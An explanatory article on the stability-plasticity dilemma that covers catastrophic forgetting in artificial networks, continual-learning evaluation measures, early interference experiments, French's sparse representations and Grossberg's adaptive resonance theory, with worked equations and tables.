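# The stability-plasticity dilemma: how brains and artificial networks learn new things without losing old ones

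## What is the stability-plasticity dilemma?

The stability-plasticity dilemma is a problem for any system, living or artificial, that learns one thing after another. Such a system needs both plasticity, the capacity to change so that it can learn something new, and stability, the capacity to resist change so that it keeps useful knowledge while learning. The two conflict wherever old and new knowledge share the same storage, as they do in brains and in artificial neural networks (computer programs, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn from examples).

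Most people can learn a new friend's face within minutes and still recognise their family, an example Grossberg (2013) gives in *Adaptive resonance theory*. If their memory were too plastic, learning the friend's face would erase their memory of the family's faces, while too much stability would keep them from learning the new face even after many meetings. Mermillod and colleagues (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe the same two extremes and add that research on neural computation had mostly treated them as separate fields.

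Artificial networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt, near-total loss of an old task when someone trains the network on a new one. They can also fail in the opposite way, slowly losing their ability to learn at all after long training on changing data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Developers commonly avoid both problems by training a network in one phase and then, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) observes, usually deploying it with its learned settings fixed. When enough new data has accumulated, companies have tended to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, at great expense, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Continual learning means training one system on a sequence of tasks or a changing stream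 of data, and is an attempt to improve on these practices.

### Where the name comes from

The idea is older than the name. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, traces a "sensitivity-stability" dilemma to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. The dilemma is how a memory can be sensitive to new input without being disrupted by it. French cites a 1987 paper by Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg for the phrase "stability-plasticity", but the phrase was already in use by then. Grossberg himself dates it to his *How does a brain build a cognitive code?* (1980), and he was using it as a section heading a few years later.

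*Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (Grossberg, 1984) describes the dilemma as the problem of how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". In one of its examples, an adult's sense of where to reach for a visible object seems fixed for life, but it adapts quickly when an experimenter fits the person with prisms that invert the view. The capacity to change was therefore there all along. The puzzle is why memory can change quickly in response to events that matter but does not change quickly in response to everything. Grossberg argued that a single nerve cell cannot distinguish which signals bear on the animal's success, so the answer has to come from interactions across the whole system. He developed adaptive resonance theory to solve this problem. In the theory, a network checks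 each input against its expectations before storing it.

### Units and weights, synapses and brain regions

An artificial network consists of units, each of which holds a number, and of connections between units, each of which has a strength called a weight. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse about the simplest network that has all the essential parts:

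$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

Here $x$ is the input, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Each unit in the middle, or "hidden", layer multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the results; the table $W_1$ holds those weights. The output units do the same with the hidden units' numbers, using the weights in $W_2$, and the result $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer. (Practical networks also pass each hidden unit's sum through a simple nonlinear function.)

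Training needs a measure of how wrong the answers are. Over $P$ examples with correct answers $y_n$, the average squared error is

$$L = \frac{1}{2P}\sum_{n=1}^{P}\lVert \hat{y}_n - y_n\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce it. The training program works out, for each weight $w$, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

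$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights, but the sum in $L$ includes only the examples now in use. If those examples all come from a new task, no term in the formula measures damage to performance on old tasks.

French placed such networks at one end of a spectrum and the lookup table at the other. A lookup table stores each item in its own row, so adding an item doesn't change the others, but the table has no output for an item it does not contain. A network stores all its items in the same weights, so it can often handle items it was not trained on. Because the weights are shared, learning new items can also change what the network stored about old ones.

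The closest equivalent of a weight in the brain is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. Two larger structures will be important later. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, holds much of a person's long-term knowledge. New memories of facts and events depend at first on the hippocampus, a smaller structure deep in each temporal lobe.

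Neuroscientists use "consolidation" for two processes. Synaptic consolidation makes a recent change at a single synapse last, and takes minutes to hours. Systems consolidation takes days to years and involves whole brain regions, as a memory comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) notes that machine learning took the word from neuroscience, where systems consolidation is thought to be how the brain makes room for new memories without overwriting old ones. But engineers often use the word for methods that make individual weights harder to change, which are more like synaptic consolidation.

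### Handwritten digits, two at a time

How badly a network forgets depends heavily on how researchers test it. The standard illustration uses MNIST, a public collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. A researcher splits the ten digits into five pairs and trains a network on 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. The researcher then tests the network on pictures of every digit. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by what the network is told during the test and what it has to work out.

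Suppose the picture shows a 3. In task-incremental learning, the tester also tells the network which pair the digit belongs to, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the tester doesn't identify the pair, but the network only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair (with the pairs in their usual order, whether it is even or odd). In class-incremental learning, the network gets only the picture and must choose among all ten digits. It therefore has to distinguish a 3 from a 1, for example, even though it never saw the two together in training.

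Van de Ven and colleagues ran each of the three twenty times on the same kind of network, pairing the digits at random. For comparison, they trained networks on all the digits together.

| Setting | What the network gets at test | What it must answer | Accuracy, one pair after another | Accuracy, all digits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | picture and pair | which of these two digits? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
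| Domain-incremental | picture only | first or second of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | picture only | which of ten digits? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The right-hand column shows that the network has plenty of room for ten digits, so it must be the order of training that hurts its performance.

The low scores that van de Ven and colleagues measured are almost exactly what a network would get if it retained only the last pair of digits. In the class-incremental setting, a network that classified the last pair correctly and got every earlier digit wrong would score 20%. In the domain-incremental setting, one that classified the last pair correctly and guessed at random on the other four would score 60%. The 84% in the task-incremental setting is partly due to the design, because each pair has its own output units, which training on later pairs doesn't change.

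So "the network forgets" can mean a moderate or a total loss on the same pictures. In the task-incremental setting, keeping a separate small network for each pair can prevent forgetting entirely, because the tester always reveals which network to use. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore argue that the real challenge in this setting is to make learning one task help with another.

All of this assumes that training comes in separate blocks with clear boundaries. Real life rarely has such boundaries, and researchers also study streams in which one task gradually changes into the next.

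### How to keep score

The usual measures all start from one table of results. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $k$ in order. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the average accuracy at that point as

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

After the last task, this is the average final accuracy. Forgetting of an earlier task $j$ is the best accuracy the network ever had on it, minus the accuracy it has now, and $F_k$ averages this over all the earlier tasks:

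$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}, \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} f_j^k$$

For plasticity, the simplest measure is accuracy on each task just after training on it. *Continual-NExT* (2026) averages this over all $T$ tasks:

$$\text{New-task accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,i}$$

In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after training on it, rises to 0.8 after the second task, then falls to 0.6 and 0.5 after later tasks. Forgetting is the drop from the highest accuracy to the final one, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure, the "backward transfer" of *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), compares the final accuracy with the initial 0.7, so it shows a loss of only 0.2. It leaves out the 0.1 that was gained after the second task and then lost.

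Researchers use several measures because each is easy to game on its own. In their 2024 review, van de Ven and colleagues imagine two models that learn two tasks in sequence. A completely rigid model scores 100% on the first task and 0% on the second, while a completely plastic model ends with 0% and 100%. Both have an average final accuracy of 50%. The rigid model would look perfect if forgetting were the only measure, since a frozen system never forgets. Measuring only accuracy on the newest task would favor the plastic model, even though it retains nothing from the first.

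Forgetting is measured against a network's own best performance, so a network that never learned the first task well has little accuracy to lose. A method that only slows learning can therefore appear to protect memory. Chaudhry and colleagues address this by also measuring intransigence, $I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$, where $a_k^*$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference network trained on all the data so far at once. If the reference network does well on a task and the continual learner does badly, the task was learnable and the continual learner was not plastic enough.

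Even a full set of end-of-task scores is incomplete. Accuracy on an old task can drop sharply when training on a new one begins, then partly recover before anyone tests it. This temporary drop is called the stability gap. The scores also don't show how quickly a model learns. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) argues that evaluations often treat plasticity as an afterthought, and proposes measuring how quickly a model adapts from a handful of examples. Storage and computation are left out too. A system can look stable because it replays every past example or keeps a separate model for every task, but Meinert and colleagues point out that this only shifts the difficulty to ever-growing storage or computation.

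### Stability is not immutability

It is tempting to read stability as "nothing changes". That is wrong in two ways.

A system can change internally without changing its behavior. In the two-layer network above, doubling every weight in $W_1$ and halving every weight in $W_2$ changes every weight and the value of every hidden unit, but leaves every output the same. Braun and colleagues treat the general case, in which replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged for any invertible matrix $Q$. Brains may use a similar freedom. The patterns of nerve-cell activity that go with a familiar place or action can shift over time, an effect called representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, 2025) suggests that this instability could be a core property of biological networks that keep learning. If so, remembering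 doesn't require keeping the weights fixed.

Some knowledge should be forgotten. The muscle commands that suited an infant's arm would be useless to an adult, and Grossberg concludes that catastrophic forgetting is "a good property" for this kind of learning. Meinert and colleagues likewise define a drop in performance as a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that still applies or may be needed again. The measures above don't make this distinction. They suit the digits because the correct answer for each image doesn't change, but if a system learned somebody's old telephone number and then the new one, they would count the correction as forgetting.

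A poor score can also mean that the system still has the old ability but cannot tell when to use it. Meinert and colleagues cite work by Kessler and others on settings where the same observation calls for opposite actions, depending on the current goal. In these settings, a learner may retain both responses and still choose the wrong one.

Even a lookup table like French's faces the dilemma when conditions change. Its old rows are safe as long as new knowledge goes into new rows. But Anand and Precup studied tables that hold estimates of future reward in a world where the rewards change. The learner must overwrite an old estimate in the same row to keep it current, and if it preserves the old estimate instead, it will be wrong for now. Extra storage doesn't solve this by itself, because the learner still has to work out which estimates to keep for when conditions change again.

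## Why does a network forget an old task when it learns a new one?

Researchers in the 1980s knew that teaching a network something new could disturb what it had already learned, but they mostly treated the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen measured the disturbance and named it "catastrophic interference".

*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes a network that did simple sums, with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit of a sum had its own row of twelve input units and switched on three neighbouring ones, so 1 and 2 shared two units, 1 and 3 shared one, and digits further apart shared none. The last four input units represented the operation, such as addition.

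McCloskey and Cohen first taught the network the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they taught it the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. A single pass through the twos cut the score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%. The score was down to 20% by the fifth pass, 1% by the tenth and zero by the fifteenth. Even the network's answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got much worse in the early passes.

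Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and kept each of the two shared sums in only one set, so each set had 16 sums. Over five runs, the average number of ones sums the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes. Cutting the hidden units from 50 to 25 or 13 made little difference. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned addition without trouble when they drew the sums at random from the whole set, so the task was not too hard.

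### Word lists and recognition tests

People forget too, so McCloskey and Cohen also needed a human comparison, which they took from a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. Volunteers learned a list of nonsense syllables, each paired with an adjective (such as "dax" with "regal"), and then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. According to *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), they could still recall more than half of it when their score on the second list had levelled off.

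McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same kind of task, with extra input units to indicate which list they were asking about. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any item on the second list right. When they asked for an old response, it tended to produce something close to the new one. They tried changing the number of hidden units, changing the learning rate, practising the first list for longer and freezing some of the weights. None of these reduced the forgetting to near the human level.

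Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that modeled another memory test, in which people study items one after another and later say which ones they have seen. His networks learned to reproduce each item they were given, but they rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also got worse at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones as they learned, or improved and then got worse, whereas people improve with more study. A likely reason is that a network with enough practice at copying can copy even items it has never seen, so every item registers as familiar. Ratcliff tried several variants of the model, and none solved both problems.

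### What a lesson on B does to A

A single unit with no hidden layer is enough to show the cause. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the unit has already learned item A and now trains on item B. Its error on B is $e_B = \hat{y}_B - y_B$, the output minus the correct answer. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights by

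$$\Delta w = -\eta\, e_B\, x_B$$

so each weight moves in proportion to its own input in B. These are also the weights that produce the answer to A, which therefore changes by

$$\Delta \hat{y}_A = \Delta w \cdot x_A = -\eta\, e_B\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

The last factor is the dot product of the two inputs, which is found by multiplying each number in A by the matching number in B and adding the results. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the dot product counts the units that are active in both, so it directly measures their overlap. In McCloskey and Cohen's network, 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 share five of their six active digit units, so training on the second sum was bound to change the answer to the first.

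The formula also has no term for how well the unit had learned A. This fits French's (1991) complaint in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times. The formula explains why the two word lists were such a severe test. They use the same syllables, so the overlap is large, and they require different answers, so the error is large too. French calls this combination the worst case in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a report on a later workshop.

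With a hidden layer there are two places where items can overlap. Take the two-layer linear network described earlier, with a single output. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the values of the hidden units for the two items, and $w_2$ holds the output weights, a small training step on B changes the answer to A by approximately

$$\Delta \hat{y}_A \approx -\eta\, e_B\left(h_A \cdot h_B + \lVert w_2\rVert^2\, x_A \cdot x_B\right)$$

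The first term comes from changes to the output weights and the second from changes to the input weights. Researchers can't always choose the inputs, but training shapes the hidden values, and most early remedies tried to change those values.

### An example with two weights

In a small version of the word-list experiment, task A is the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2, and task B is the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 0. The first number in each input represents the syllable, which appears in both lists, and the second is a marker that is on only for the first list.

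The weights (1, 1) solve A, since 1 + 1 = 2, but they give 1 for B instead of 0. Training on B alone can change only the first weight, because the second input is zero in B. That weight falls to 0, leaving the weights at (0, 1). B is now right, but the answer to A has dropped from 2 to 1.

The unit could have learned both tasks. Any weights that add up to 2 solve A, and any weights that begin with 0 solve B, so (0, 2) solves both. Reaching (0, 2) requires raising the second weight, which only examples of A can do. Interleaved learning, which mixes examples of old and new material, supplies them. The table compares training on B alone with interleaved training, both at a learning rate of 0.5. A round is one step on B when training on B alone, and one step on B followed by one on A when interleaving.

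| | B only: weights | Answer to A | Answer to B | Mixed: weights | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After 1 round | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | (0.75, 1.25) | 2 | 0.75 |
| After 2 rounds | (0.25, 1) | 1.25 | 0.25 | (0.56, 1.44) | 2 | 0.56 |
| In the limit | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Mixing the tasks slows the learning of B. The error on B halves in every round when the unit trains on B alone, but it falls by only a quarter in a mixed round, because each step on A undoes part of the previous step on B. Each mixed round also takes twice as many steps.

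The overlap that causes interference here also allows the unit to generalise. Suppose the unit starts with weights (0, 0) and trains only on A. It ends at (1, 1), which changes its answer to B from 0 to 1. This change is interference because the correct answer to B is 0, but if the correct answer were 1, the unit would have learned B without training on it. Had the two inputs been (1, 0) and (0, 1), their dot product would be zero, and learning one would not affect the answer to the other.

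McClelland and colleagues show how useful the overlap can be in a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They taught it only what kind of thing a sparrow is, while continuing to train it on the earlier facts. The network came to represent the sparrow much as it did the robin and the canary, and it then gave sensible answers about what a sparrow has and can do. It could not have carried this knowledge over if its patterns for these birds had not overlapped.

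### French's sparse representations

French proposed a compromise in which each item strongly activates only a few hidden units. Two items will then seldom share many units, but they will still have some overlap to support generalisation. He called such representations "semi-distributed", though "sparse" is the more common term.

He measured the overlap of two items by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over all the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Like the dot product, this measure is zero for activations between 0 and 1 exactly when no unit is active in both patterns.

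To make the patterns sparse, French added a step to training that he called activation sharpening. For each example, the program finds the $k$ most active hidden units, raises their activations slightly and lowers the rest:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \alpha(1 - A_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{for the } k \text{ most active units}$$

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - \alpha A_{\text{old}} \quad \text{for the others}$$

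With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value French used, a chosen unit at 0.9 rises to 0.92 and an unchosen one at 0.5 falls to 0.4. The program then adjusts the input weights so that the network produces something closer to the sharpened pattern by itself, and ordinary training continues. Gradient descent barely changes the weights attached to a nearly inactive unit, so learning a new item that activates few units leaves most of the old weights almost unchanged.

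French tried this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. He trained it on eleven associations, taught it one more, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven.

| Hidden units sharpened | Average cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the larger averages may be too low. Sharpening two units worked best, which fits his suggestion to sharpen the fewest units that give more combinations than there are items to store. With eight hidden units, there are only eight ways to pick one, too few for eleven associations, but 28 ways to pick two. Sharpening more units than necessary brings back the overlap.

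Sharpening is limited because there are few very sparse patterns, and French acknowledged in his workshop report that it was ineffective on large sets of data. His next technique, prototype biasing, used a second network to learn a typical hidden pattern for each correct answer. Training moved each new item's hidden pattern towards the typical pattern for its answer, and away from the previous item's pattern to the extent that their answers differed. This seems to fit the formula better, since overlap does harm only between items that need different answers.

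Researchers disagreed about how much sparseness harms generalisation. French thought in 1991 that some loss was inevitable, because less of the network takes part in each answer, but he had not yet measured it. McClelland and colleagues cite him for a "dramatic reduction" in how far a network can exploit shared structure. At the workshop, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky reported simulations in which activation sharpening reduced interference without making generalisation worse. Generalisation did suffer in models that gave each hidden unit its own fixed, separate region of the possible inputs. So the loss seems to depend on which overlap a method removes. The formula gives a reason to expect this, because a method that removed overlap between all items would also remove transfer.

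Lewandowsky also reduced forgetting substantially in his simulations with a simpler remedy, coding the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Two random patterns of zeros and ones, each with half its units on, both have a 1 at about a quarter of the units, so their dot product is well above zero. With −1 and 1, every match adds one to the dot product and every mismatch subtracts one, so the dot product of two random patterns is close to zero. The recoding can't do much for items that are alike, such as 1 + 3 and 2 + 3.

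### How much is really gone?

In the two-weight example, training on B reduces the answer to A from 2 to 1, not to 0. A test that counted only correct answers would score A as lost, even though half of the answer remains. Retraining on A alone then moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5). Training fully on B again moves them to (0, 1.5), where the answer to A is off by 0.5. After another round of training on A and then B, it is off by 0.25. Even strict alternation between the tasks therefore gradually brings the weights closer to a solution that works for both.

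Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for such hidden remains by measuring "savings", which is how much faster a learner relearns something than it would learn comparable new material. Hermann Ebbinghaus had applied this measure to human memory in 1885. They trained the network on the ones and then on the twos, after which it got 12.5% of the ones right. Then they retrained it on the ones together with a new set, the threes. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

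The jump to 97.5% exaggerates how much of the network's earlier learning survived. Over the first five passes, the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never practised, as on the ones. It did clearly better on the ones only over the first 25 passes. That advantage was real, because a control network learned both sets equally easily from scratch.

Hetherington and Seidenberg give another example from a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 English words. Twenty trials of training on "pint" made its pronunciation of "tint" worse, and two trials on "tint" then made it better than it had been at the start.

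Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that much of the catastrophic forgetting came from training in strict blocks. Children start the twos before they finish the ones, and their worksheets mix old sums with new. When the researchers phased in each new set while gradually phasing out the old sets, the network still got 91% of the ones sums right after 2,730 practice trials that included none of them. The two-weight unit suggests why this can happen. At (0, 2) the error on B is zero, so further practice on B changes nothing. But the schedule worked only because the old sums were still available during the changeover, and a learner that cannot get its old examples back cannot use it. McClelland and colleagues later based a theory of why the brain has two learning systems on this mixing of old and new experience.

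### Starting with some knowledge

All of these networks began with random weights, whereas an adult who learns a new word list already knows a language. At the workshop, Phil Hetherington, who co-authored the savings experiments, described networks he had first trained on many items of the same type as those they later learned in sequence. These networks showed almost no interference on the savings measure.

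French's workshop report attributes this to reduced overlap, because earlier knowledge led the network to give new items more distinct hidden patterns than an untrained network would. A second explanation is that the error term $e_B$ starts small. A network that has learned the regularities of English spelling will pronounce most new words nearly correctly at the first attempt, so its weights hardly need to change. This explanation applies only where there are regularities to learn. That may be why "prelearned memory" did not cure forgetting in a version of Ratcliff's model, since recognition tests typically use lists of unrelated items.

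Experiments on much larger networks have since supported the early result. *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, using ResNets, a common design for recognising images, and Transformers, the design behind most language models. The pretrained networks forgot significantly less, and their resistance to forgetting grew with the size of both the network and the pretraining data. In the small networks of 1989, which had no pretraining, adding hidden units made almost no difference to forgetting.

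## Can a network tell when to store something new?

Under gradient descent, the items that fit worst with a network's existing knowledge change it most, because they produce the largest errors. In adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Grossberg introduced in 1976 and developed largely with Gail Carpenter, a network instead adjusts a stored category only when the input already fits it fairly well. If the input fits no category, a new unit stores it and the old categories don't change.

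### One input, step by step

The simplest version, ART 1, takes inputs of zeros and ones, where a 1 marks a feature that is present. It has one unit for each feature and one for each category. Each category has a prototype $w$, which lists the features expected of its members. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended ART 1's rules to features that vary in degree. Below, $I \wedge w$ is the pattern of features shared by the input $I$ and the prototype, and $|I|$ is the number of ones in $I$.

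1. **Choice.** The feature units send signals to all the category units, and the category with the highest score becomes active:

$$T_j = \frac{|I \wedge w_j|}{\alpha + |w_j|}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The score is close to 1 when the input contains the whole prototype, and $\alpha$ breaks near-ties in favour of larger prototypes.

2. **Expectation.** The active category sends its prototype back to the feature units, and only the features found in both patterns stay active.

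3. **Match.** The network compares the surviving share of the input with a threshold $\rho$, the vigilance. The category passes if

$$\frac{|I \wedge w|}{|I|} \ge \rho$$

4. **Learning or search.** If the category passes, the two sets of units keep exciting each other (the "resonance" of the name) and the prototype becomes $w \leftarrow I \wedge w$. If it fails, a reset signal switches it off and the category with the next-highest score becomes active. When every stored category has failed, an unused unit takes the input as its prototype.

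Suppose the network has stored one prototype, (1,1,0,0), and the input is (1,1,1,1). The prototype covers two of the input's four features, so the match is 0.5. With a vigilance of 0.4, the network assigns the input to the existing category, and the prototype stays at (1,1,0,0). With a vigilance of 0.7, it creates a new category for the input.

Because the match is a proportion, one mismatched feature matters less in a pattern with many features. Carpenter and Grossberg illustrated this in 1986 with two three-feature patterns that differ in one feature. Adding the same 28 features to both raised the match from 2/3 to 30/31. A vigilance of 0.8 would separate the original patterns but group the expanded ones.

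A teacher can also correct the grouping. Suppose that at a vigilance of 0.4 the network puts (1,1,1,1) in the first category, which leads to a wrong label. In ARTMAP, the version of ART that learns from labels, the vigilance then rises to just above 0.5, barely enough to reject the category and restart the search. This rule, which Grossberg calls match tracking, keeps categories as general as the labels allow.

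### Why prototypes shrink

The learning rule can remove features from a prototype but never add them. The table shows the same network processing four inputs at a vigilance of 0.7.

| Input | Result | Prototypes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | matches the first category at 0.5; opens a new one | (1,1,0,0), (1,1,1,1) |
| (1,0,0,0) | matches the first at 1; the first shrinks | (1,0,0,0), (1,1,1,1) |
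| (1,1,0,0) | matches the first at 0.5, then the second at 1; the second shrinks | (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0) |
| (1,1,1,1) | matches the second at 0.5 and the first at 0.25; opens a new one | (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (1,1,1,1) |

No level of vigilance could have kept (1,0,0,0) out of the first category, because the match measures how much of the input the prototype covers and ignores features that the prototype has but the input lacks. If the features are strokes, for example, every F will fully match a stored E. Once the first prototype has shrunk, the pattern it originally stood for matches it at only 0.5. That pattern moves to the second category and displaces (1,1,1,1), which then has to go into a third.

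Over a long stream of inputs, prototypes keep shrinking until they match almost nothing, and the network keeps adding new ones. This is called category proliferation. Carpenter and colleagues produced it by giving a network random points in a square.

Their remedy, complement coding, gives each feature a second input that is on when the feature is absent. The pattern (1,1,0,0) becomes (1,1,0,0,0,0,1,1), and (1,0,0,0) becomes (1,0,0,0,0,1,1,1). The two coded patterns share three of their four ones, so the match is 0.75. The prototype shrinks to (1,0,0,0,0,0,1,1), but the original pattern still matches it at 0.75, above the vigilance of 0.7.

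In general, complement coding ensures that a category still accepts every input it has learned. With $M$ features, the values in each coded input add up to exactly $M$, and a category can accept an input only if its prototype would still total at least $\rho M$ after learning it. Every input the category has learned still contains the shrunken prototype, so they all still pass this test. Complement coding doubles the number of input units. When Carpenter and colleagues used it on the same random points, eight categories covered the whole square.

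### What the theorem covers

Carpenter and colleagues proved that Fuzzy ART with complement coding and fast learning (prototypes change fully in one step) forms stable categories for any sequence of inputs. Their proof uses the fact that weights can only fall, so each must eventually settle. With inputs of zeros and ones, each weight can change only once, from 1 to 0. If $\alpha$ is also close to zero, all weights settle after a single pass through a finite set of inputs. *A Modified ART 1 Algorithm* (1995) lists a similar property for ART 1, whose weights settle after finitely many learning trials on any list of binary inputs.

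All this requires the network to have enough unused units. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the categories are correct, and even after the weights have settled, an input may select a different category from the one that first learned it. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) defines stability in a similarly narrow way. It requires that a prototype never return to a value it has left and that endless inputs produce a finite number of categories, but not that the network keep useful knowledge.

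Grossberg (2021), in *Toward Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, also says that a theorem he proved with Michael Cohen in 1983 guarantees stable memories. But the theorem shows that the units' activity settles when the connection strengths are fixed, so it doesn't address whether new learning damages old learning.

ART's guarantee of stability depends on weights that can only decrease, and the match test isn't sufficient on its own. In 1989 Moore analysed a similar algorithm that also had a match threshold, but whose prototypes moved towards each new input, and found that the prototypes could cycle forever.

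This has a cost, because a single noisy input can delete a feature for good. Carpenter and colleagues therefore offer an option in which a new category learns at once but later changes are partial:

$$w \leftarrow \beta(I \wedge w) + (1-\beta)w$$

They argue that only a persistent change will then remove a feature. But the weight still cannot recover, so with $\beta = 0.1$, ten accidental absences reduce it from 1 to about 0.35, no matter how far apart they are.

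### Does the brain work this way?

Grossberg proposed ART as a theory of the brain, but the engineering versions leave out most of the biology. Carpenter and colleagues call Fuzzy ART "an algorithm, rather than a locally defined neural model". Fuzzy ART keeps the expectation, the match and the search, but it omits the timed pulses, the cortical layers and the chemical fatigue that helps switch off a rejected category in the full theory.

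The best-supported part of the theory concerns attention. ART predicts that a signal from a higher brain area can prepare cells in a lower one but cannot normally make them fire unless matching input arrives from the senses. In a 1994 study that Grossberg cites, Sillito and colleagues found that feedback from the visual cortex to the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes, affected only cells that the retina was already exciting. The feedback also made cells with matching signals fire together. Grossberg had predicted this arrangement for that pathway in 1976. The finding shows how expectation affects perception, but it doesn't show that a match permits learning.

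A later model, which Grossberg built with Versace in 2008, addresses learning more directly. In it, a match produces fast "gamma" rhythms that help synapses change, and a mismatch produces slower "beta" rhythms that help prevent synapses from changing. Grossberg cites supporting recordings from the visual cortex, the hippocampus and an area that controls eye movements.

In the same model, acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, plays the role of vigilance. A mismatch causes a group of cells called the nucleus basalis to release more of it into the cortex, which promotes a search for finer categories. Grossberg and Seidman had already predicted that some autistic people have constantly high vigilance and so learn overly specific categories. As support, Grossberg cites a 2001 study that found abnormal acetylcholine activity in the cortex of autistic people, correlated with abnormalities in the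 nucleus basalis. He also cites two 2010 experiments that tested the prediction, but doesn't report their results. The evidence he gives is thin, because acetylcholine has many functions and a correlation can't show that vigilance is the one affected.

*Normal and Amnesic Learning, Recognition, and Memory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1993) applied ART to amnesia. In ART, the hippocampus is part of the system that detects mismatches and starts the search. A familiar input reaches its category without a search, so losing the hippocampus should spare old categories but make new ones hard to form. This fits the broad pattern in people with hippocampal damage, who keep much of their older knowledge but struggle to form new memories. However, a theory in which the hippocampus itself stores new memories predicts the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

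The proof that Fuzzy ART is stable requires weights that can only decrease, and none of this evidence bears on whether brains meet that requirement. Even if brains do use expectations to control learning, their memories may be stable for a different reason than Fuzzy ART's.

### Does ART solve the dilemma?

In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Grossberg (2020) claims that ART solves the dilemma and that deep learning (training many-layered networks by gradient descent) does not. He compares the usual remedies for forgetting to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to improve Ptolemy's model of the planets. He limits the claim to recognition because he thinks movement needs a different kind of learning, driven by mismatches.

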